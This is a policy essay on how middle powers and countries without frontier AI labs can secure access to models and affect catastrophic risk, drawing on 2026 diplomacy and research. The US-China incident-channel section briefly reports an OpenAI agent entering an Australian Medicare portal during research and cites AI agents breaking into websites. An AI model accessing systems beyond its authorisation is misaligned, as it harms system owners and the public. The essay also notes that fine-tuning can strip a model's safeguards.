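A weaker model can still be the better choice for a particular job. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, and the canton doesn't have to send the documents abroad.

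Relying on a weaker national model is harder to justify for defence against hackers. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Import Imperatives* that attackers will get AI close to the frontier by stealing it, getting around its safeguards or downloading open models, so a country that defends itself with something weaker accepts a "security deficit". This is an argument against using only a national model, and India can also use foreign ones.

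More national models also mean more developers to oversee. By June 2026 there were 21 projects to train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. For now these projects probably add little to catastrophic risk, since anyone who wants to misuse AI can download a stronger model. That would change if one of them reached the frontier. Its government would then have to regulate a company it had paid to create, which could be difficult, judging by France's support for lighter European rules while Mistral was lobbying for them.

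### Macron's third way

One way to afford a frontier model is to share the cost. On 22 September 2026, in his last speech to the UN General Assembly as France's president, Emmanuel Macron asked countries that do not want to become "vassals" of either great power to combine their computing power and investment. They would jointly build and share an open-source frontier model, according to Duma's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026). GZERO Media lists India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states among those he invited.

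None of these reports gives a cost. The Brookings paper, which proposes a related effort in robotics and industrial AI, estimates that such a coalition would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. The most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

The idea of a shared frontier model has produced little so far. Twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement that autumn asking for measures to control frontier models, but it did not set up a project to build one. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as "just a call to action".

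Europe has pooled resources before, with mixed results. Airbus became a leading aircraft maker because it was a company with its own money, responsibility for delivery and launch customers that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, never produced a competitor to the American clouds. It had a standards association but little capital, and no single party was responsible for delivering a product. Brookings adds that the EU's tender for large AI computing centres, which opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites. The first should open in about mid-2028.

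Regulators would find one shared lab easier to oversee than ten national ones. Macron also wants countries to be able to audit the models they use, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. But an open frontier model would also make its abilities available to attackers. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leicht warned that defenders would have limited time, because everyone in the world would have any dangerous new ability within about four months. The coalition could withhold the weights of a model that failed its safety tests, but it would then give up the promise of open source for its most powerful models.

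### Kazakhstan's minerals and electricity

A country can also try to protect itself by controlling something that AI companies need. Taiwan has its chip factories, the Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea has memory chips. Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, has critical minerals and cheap electricity. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes how Kazakhstan has used them.

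In June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became one of 29 founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan's government has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data centre valley". Local officials say Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

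The drawbacks are mostly political. The US State Department has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, calls her country's position "very precarious". Kazakhstan has attracted money from both sides, but that doesn't show that either would keep supplying it with the best AI in a crisis.

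Forethought, a research group, suggests that countries host data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The French AI and Digital Council doubted that hosting would prevent a cut-off. The events of June 2026 support that doubt, because a company's guarantee does not bind the American government. Hosting would help more if the American government also had something to lose, for example because American users relied on the same data centres.

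Leicht has also proposed that European industry combine its data and expertise with American frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this kind of bargain in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) and predicts "further capture" by the American labs. Her objection is stronger for data than for chipmaking machines, because a supplier can stop shipping machines but a company cannot take back what a model has learned from its factory data.

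A government could use its leverage to reduce catastrophic risk, for example by demanding early warning of dangerous incidents. It could also increase the risk if it demanded access to a powerful model that the developer wanted to limit to a few trusted users.

### Saudi Arabia and Chinese open-weight models

The cheapest alternative to an American model is often a free Chinese one. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic abilities. State-backed projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen models. American models are still more common, with Meta's Llama appearing in 14 of the 25 projects that name the model they started from.

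In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain presented a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. The model costs almost nothing to copy, so the Saudis pay mainly for the machines, electricity and engineers.

Whether this ends Saudi Arabia's dependence depends on what a supplier could still take away. Once Humain has an open model's weights on its own machines, neither the developer nor Beijing can recall them, raise their price or alter them. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that a government with authority over an AI company also has authority over its model "wherever in the world it runs", which is true of closed models but overstates the control a government has over open ones.

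Chinese labs must register models with the state before releasing them to the public, which gives officials a chance to withhold new versions. If officials stopped all new open releases and nobody else published anything as good, a user whose model was four months behind the frontier would be 16 months behind a year later. That delay would hardly matter for summarising letters, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid. A developer may also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons, as Meta did when it kept Muse Spark closed.

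Humain can keep using the Nvidia chips it has, but it would need American permission to add more. It now relies on China for new models and on the United States for the hardware to run them.

Some countries need technical help as well. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct support from the Chinese company 01.AI. If the company withdrew its engineers, Kazakhstan would need its own people to repair and update the system.

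Chinese open weights therefore end a country's dependence for work that the current model already does well. The country still depends on others for future releases, chips and expertise, but losing access to these would affect it more slowly, leaving it more time to find substitutes.

Open models also move some responsibility for safety to the user. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but a downloaded copy is monitored only if its new owner does it. Saudi use of a public model doesn't give criminals anything they couldn't already download. Still, governments that build their services on open releases have a reason to oppose limits on such releases, even when the next model may be dangerous.

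### Singapore's many suppliers

Singapore has tried to use both American and Chinese AI. Its government backs a project based on the Chinese model Qwen, the American company Anthropic is opening an office there, and the country is considering joining China's AI organisation. The World Bank recommends that developing countries use a similar mix of providers. The main argument for this approach, made in WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), is that models near the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses.

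Fast adoption avoids the cost of a training run, but a country still has to pay for subscriptions, staff and the ability to switch. It also gives the country no right to the newest models. In May 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume that it would always get frontier models early. His remarks appear in an analysis by ORF Middle East, a think tank.

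Forethought hopes that heavy use of frontier AI will protect countries from being cut off, because an AI company loses more money when it cuts off a larger customer. That loss may deter a company, but the American government ordered the cut-off in June 2026, and Anthropic complied at its own expense.

This strategy adds no new developers for regulators to oversee, but it puts AI into more hospitals, banks and ministries, so more would go wrong if the models failed. Using several suppliers gives little protection against a fault they all share, and frontier models may share faults because their developers use similar training methods.

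### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which of these strategies is best depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, writing in October 2026, base their advice to middle powers on the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds that they call Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

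In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies pull far ahead, protect their methods and prevent others from using their models' answers to train cheaper ones. The United States then has the means and a motive to keep the best models from foreigners. Some middle powers could best protect themselves by supplying something the frontier companies cannot do without.

The table applies the two variables to the five strategies. Only the first row follows Carnegie's own account, and the others are inferences.

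| Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Leverage over a needed input | Substitutes are poor and Washington wants to restrict access |
| Fast | Small | Fast adoption, with open-weight models at home | Good models are cheap, so the gains go to whoever can reorganise quickly |
| Slow | Large | Leverage, and perhaps a pooled model | Access is still valuable, but a coalition has time to catch up |
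| Slow | Small | Several suppliers, with national models for special needs | AI becomes an ordinary product that many companies sell |

Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the best models, so countries that rely on them may give up little at present, though this depends on the use. A four-month lag may not matter to a school, but it may matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newer model. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects the gap to widen because American labs can use their best models to develop the next ones and spend the revenue on more compute. If he is right, open-weight models will become a weaker form of insurance.

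Winter-Levy and colleagues favour supply-chain leverage because it is useful in almost all of these futures, and most useful in those where AI most threatens middle powers. A country that makes memory chips would earn money from them even if nobody restricted access to AI. A national model, by comparison, may become obsolete if AI advances quickly and unnecessary if AI is cheap.

They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. The example shows how much a country can gain, but it is little evidence of how often such bets succeed, since they don't also cite countries that made similar bets and failed.

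Using exports as leverage is also risky. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their chipmaking machines and memory chips to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. American rules already apply to some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology, so the United States may have a say over the exports a government hoped to bargain with.

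### Countries with nothing to withhold

Most poor countries make no chips, memory or lithography machines, so Carnegie's favoured strategy is of little use to them. A few have minerals that help, such as Congo's tantalum and Indonesia's nickel and copper. But a government that relies on mining revenue may be unable to stop exports for long, and buyers with stockpiles can wait for them to resume.

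The other strategies are also harder for poor countries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues for AI adoption by middle powers partly because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. It says the least developed countries lack these. Public computing power is also very unevenly distributed. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia grew from 3 to 44, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, while South Asia and Latin America have only a few each.

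A country without leverage can align itself with one great power. Chatham House says this can bring stability and advanced technology without the full cost of developing it, but leaves the country vulnerable if relations worsen or the great power's priorities change.

Poor countries have some diplomatic value. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that China has to court other countries because the United States already has a strong network of allies. China has given official grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya. A government that can still choose between the two powers may get better terms from both, though American pressure to join one group would weaken its position.

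Small projects can also protect against some losses. The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. It hopes to serve around 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the third. A centre of that size could adapt open-weight models to African languages and teach people to keep them running if foreign help stopped, though it could not train a frontier model or influence the US government.

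## Whether countries without frontier labs can affect catastrophic risk

A country with nothing to withhold from the frontier companies might seem to have no influence over whether their models cause a catastrophe. Most research on preventing one has focused on what governments could do in the United States, China and Europe, as if everyone else were a bystander. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that this is a mistake. They worried about future AI that outperforms the best people at advanced tasks, carries out its own plans and has goals that conflict with human values. They gave four reasons why developing countries could affect whether anyone builds such a system:

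- They may host the computers that companies use for training.
- Their workers supply human feedback for training.
- Their developers may fine-tune open models into dangerous ones.
- Their governments carry weight when countries write rules together.

The first three depend on how companies build AI, so whether they hold can change from year to year. Much of the evidence also comes from India and Singapore. Abungu and colleagues count Singapore as part of the Global South, as the UN does, although it is one of the richest countries in the world per head. In a 2023 AI ranking they cite, Singapore came third and Kenya came last, at 62nd, so we can infer little about Kenya's importance from Singapore's.

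### Hosting the computers

People who chat with a model want quick answers, so it helps to have a data centre nearby. Training involves much less traffic with users, so a company could do it in a distant country with cheap land and tax breaks. Abungu and colleagues also pointed to India's public supercomputers, the fastest of which ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and to plans by Amazon and Microsoft to each add more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years.

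They took 10 megawatts as the minimum for a data centre that could train the most capable models. That figure is now far too low, since xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts by 2025. They cite as evidence a 10-megawatt solar farm that serves an Amazon data centre in South Africa, but in full sun it could supply only a thirtieth of the power Colossus needed.

India looks more likely to host frontier AI training than it did in 2023. In October 2025 Google announced an investment of about $15 billion over five years in an AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also have large projects. But companies rarely say where they train a model, so it's hard to tell whether these sites will train frontier models or mostly answer users' questions.

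Abungu and colleagues thought that the United States was unlikely to keep the best chips from countries like India, but it has since moved some way towards doing so for other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips there, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian company therefore needs the US government's permission to build a large AI data centre in Malaysia, while Amazon doesn't. The host government keeps its power over land, electricity and local law, but the operator is more likely to be a company that answers to the US government.

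### Supplying human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that predicts what people will prefer, and then trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

The evidence that this work happens in poor countries was mixed even in 2023. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company, to help make models less harmful, and Sama reportedly paid data labellers in Kenya $13 to $16 a day. But Anthropic used workers in the United States for one of the main published studies of human feedback, and OpenAI hired 40 people for another through platforms with freelancers all over the world.

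Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support for workers and tax the contractors more. This would make feedback more expensive and so make highly capable AI harder to build. Donors could use aid and loan conditions to encourage countries that fear losing the business. They concede that the labs may just pay the higher price, which seems likely based on a rough estimate. If 10,000 workers (an invented number) earned $16 a day for 250 days a year, their wages would total $40 million. Doubling their wages would add another $40 million a year, less than 1% of what the hardware for Colossus cost.

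The plan could also backfire. Companies use human feedback, among other methods, to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that wanted to save money might cut that part first. It could also have another AI model compare the answers. Abungu and colleagues foresaw this but expected people to keep a major role. Since then, DeepSeek has trained R1 to reason largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Companies still need people to judge answers that no program can mark, but much of that work requires specialists. Better pay would be good for Kenyan labellers, but it would probably do very little to reduce catastrophic risk.

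### Fine-tuning open models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. In 2023, researchers created Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests then showed that such imitations had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and lacked much of its knowledge. Abungu and colleagues reported this weakness, but pointed to a later model, Orca, that did better because it learned from detailed explanations.

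This claim has become stronger. Open-weight models trail the best models by only about four months, so a developer in Bangalore or Lagos can now start from a model that is almost as good as the leading ones instead of having to imitate one. Developers can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which takes much less computing power than training a new model.

The companies releasing open models have changed, however. Meta, the paper's main example of a company committed to openness, has since kept its newest model, Muse Spark, closed. Many of the strongest open models now come from China. An Indian developer can make a dangerous version of one, but a few Chinese companies and their regulators decide how capable the original is.

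Abungu and colleagues want governments to require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess and report the risks. If a fine-tuned model is about as capable as the leading ones and the assessment finds a severe risk, the developer would need approval to release it. They think India and Singapore could enforce this because both have competent tax authorities. But an Indian law would not reach a criminal group that downloads the same model elsewhere, so any one country's rules can help a little but can't solve the problem alone.

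### Climate talks and medicine patents

The paper supports its fourth claim with several historical cases and examines two at length: climate talks and medicine patents. At the time of the 2015 Paris climate conference, India was the world's third-largest emitter and still relied on coal to reduce poverty. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that rich countries should make the deepest cuts and leave developing countries room to grow. The final agreement calls on rich countries to lead with economy-wide cuts and only encourages developing countries to move toward them.

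Abungu and colleagues are certain that India and its supporters made a big difference. They are probably right, though the idea of different duties for rich and poor countries had been in the climate convention since 1992. The American delegation also had a large effect on the same article. In the last hours of the conference, it insisted on replacing "shall" with "should", because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

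The other case concerns medicines. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) TRIPS agreement of 1994 required members to protect drug patents for 20 years. When AIDS was killing large numbers of people in Africa, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patents. In June 2001 the African members and 17 other countries presented their case to the WTO. That November, ministers meeting in Doha confirmed that governments could decide for themselves when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets a company make a patented drug without the owner's consent.

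The Doha declaration helped countries that had drug factories. A 2003 decision let countries without factories import copies of patented drugs, but for years only Rwanda did so, buying an AIDS medicine from Canada.

In both cases, developing countries changed international rules to win more freedom for themselves, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would require other countries' companies to accept limits. The paper's nuclear weapons example is a closer comparison. Non-aligned countries used the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to press the nuclear powers for a fairer process, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

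Recent UN decisions on AI follow a similar pattern. In August 2025 the General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Countries without frontier labs were therefore able to set up a new source of evidence over American objections, but they gained no power over the labs because the panel can only advise.

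### If governments decide that AI is essential to development

Such influence could also increase the risk. Abungu and colleagues warn that if governments come to believe their countries need highly capable AI to develop, they might support weaker international rules so that AI advances faster. They might also stop enforcing privacy laws to give developers more data, tolerate poor conditions for data workers, or offer lightly regulated places to train frontier models.

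In 2023, the evidence that countries without frontier labs want AI was a few African AI strategies and a report that promised large gains for African economies. Governments in the UN's consultation have since put capacity-building first. But a government can want the technology and still support limits on it. Brazil, for example, asked in Geneva for both regulatory freedom and independent audits.

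The United States, which already has frontier labs, is the most powerful opponent of international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump opposed any global regulation that could control AI, while Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

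To prevent the outcome they fear, Abungu and colleagues recommend training officials in the risks and including developing countries in negotiations from the start. They argue that countries that have to fight for a place in the talks will distrust whatever the others agree to.

### Talks between two capitals

The argument against this is that a few companies and two governments make the important decisions. The companies decide what to train and when to release it, and only the US and Chinese governments can order most of them to stop. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI, and the diplomacy of autumn 2026 mostly supports him.

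On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of incidents. Bessent spoke of transparency between "the number one and the number two AI powers". Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed it the next day as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, in which the two governments promise a further exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

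In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

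The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Just over a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

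The leaders discussed AI again in November, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the promised formal session. Two days before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Both governments described the dialogue and the channel as bilateral, and neither announced a role for anyone else. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for separate talks in Shenzhen, but nothing suggests he took part in the AI dialogue.

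Leaving out other countries has practical consequences. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June was in Australia, so the channel might not have carried a warning about it. If an incident affected all three countries, the Chinese government could hear of it before the Australian government.

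The channel may not achieve much for its two members either. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on what counts as serious. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Other countries have some influence over the companies. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which wouldn't depend on Trump and Xi, though a poorer country with a smaller market might find such a rule harder to enforce.

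### Five levers compared

Researchers, diplomats and officials have suggested several ways for countries without frontier labs to reduce catastrophic risk. These proposals differ most in whose consent they need.

| Lever | What countries would have to provide | Whose consent they would need | What it might achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing through a regional safety institute | Testers, hardware and steady funding | Nobody's for open-weight models; the developer's for closed models before release | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
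| Conditions on hosting data centres | Large sites, inspectors and common rules among hosts | The operator's, and often Washington's for the chips | Reports of large training runs |
| Joint purchasing | A shared contract and a large combined budget | The supplier's | Safety tests and incident notices as terms of sale |
| Mediation by middle powers | Diplomats and technical experts whom both sides trust | Washington's and Beijing's | Ways to check what the two powers promise each other |
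| Claims for compensation | A law or treaty, and evidence of who caused the harm | The developer's government, for a treaty | A financial reason to take care before release |

Shared testing is the easiest option to start. The African Union institute that Orembo proposes could buy hardware to test open-weight models for as little as $40,000, though salaries would cost more. If its testers found a dangerous ability, they could warn network defenders and the developer could fix the next version, but nobody could recall the copies already in use. Labs with closed models lack people who can test safeguards in Hausa or Amharic, and the institute could provide them.

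Countries without frontier labs can act directly on training only by setting conditions on the data centres they host. Abungu and colleagues propose random inspections of data centres, heavy penalties for companies that fail to report large training runs, and close cooperation with American or international regulators. An inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter, but would need the operator's records to know whether the machines were training a model or serving customers.

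Host countries also compete with one another. A company that dislikes Indonesia's rules can build in Malaysia, so common rules would help. A host's bargaining position usually improves once a foreign company has built something it can't move. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, with mines among the main examples. It should apply less to data centres, because chips age within a few years and the company can put each round of replacements in another country.

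Latin American and Caribbean governments have bought vaccines together since the late 1970s through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization, which gets them lower prices than most would get alone. Health ministries could likewise buy AI together and ask suppliers to run safety tests in their languages and report incidents promptly. The contract would have to cover more than the products they buy. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing research for OpenAI, so a promise to report faults in products sold to Australia would not have covered it.

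Countries without frontier labs might mediate, as Sweden did during the Cold War. In 1976, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing nuclear weapons, Sweden persuaded other governments to set up a group of seismologists to work out how to tell explosions from earthquakes. Negotiators drew on the group's work when they wrote the 1996 test ban treaty, which has still not entered into force. Singapore or Switzerland might play a similar role in AI by offering a neutral laboratory to check the test results that the United States and China exchange. But the two powers already talk directly, and they would have to want the help. Other countries could make a smaller request, that the two powers pass on any alert that concerns a third country.

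Compensation has a precedent in space law. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell to earth and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. A 1972 treaty makes a state that launches an object liable for any damage the object does on the ground. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. In that case the claim was small, the responsible state was obvious, and the treaty was already in place.

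No such treaty exists for AI, and Trump's opposition to global regulation makes one unlikely while he is president. A country could pass its own liability law, but it would have trouble collecting money from a company with no assets there. Liability would be useful mainly for how it changed the behavior of insurers and executives before any harm occurred, and they would worry much more about a claim from the European Union than one from Rwanda.
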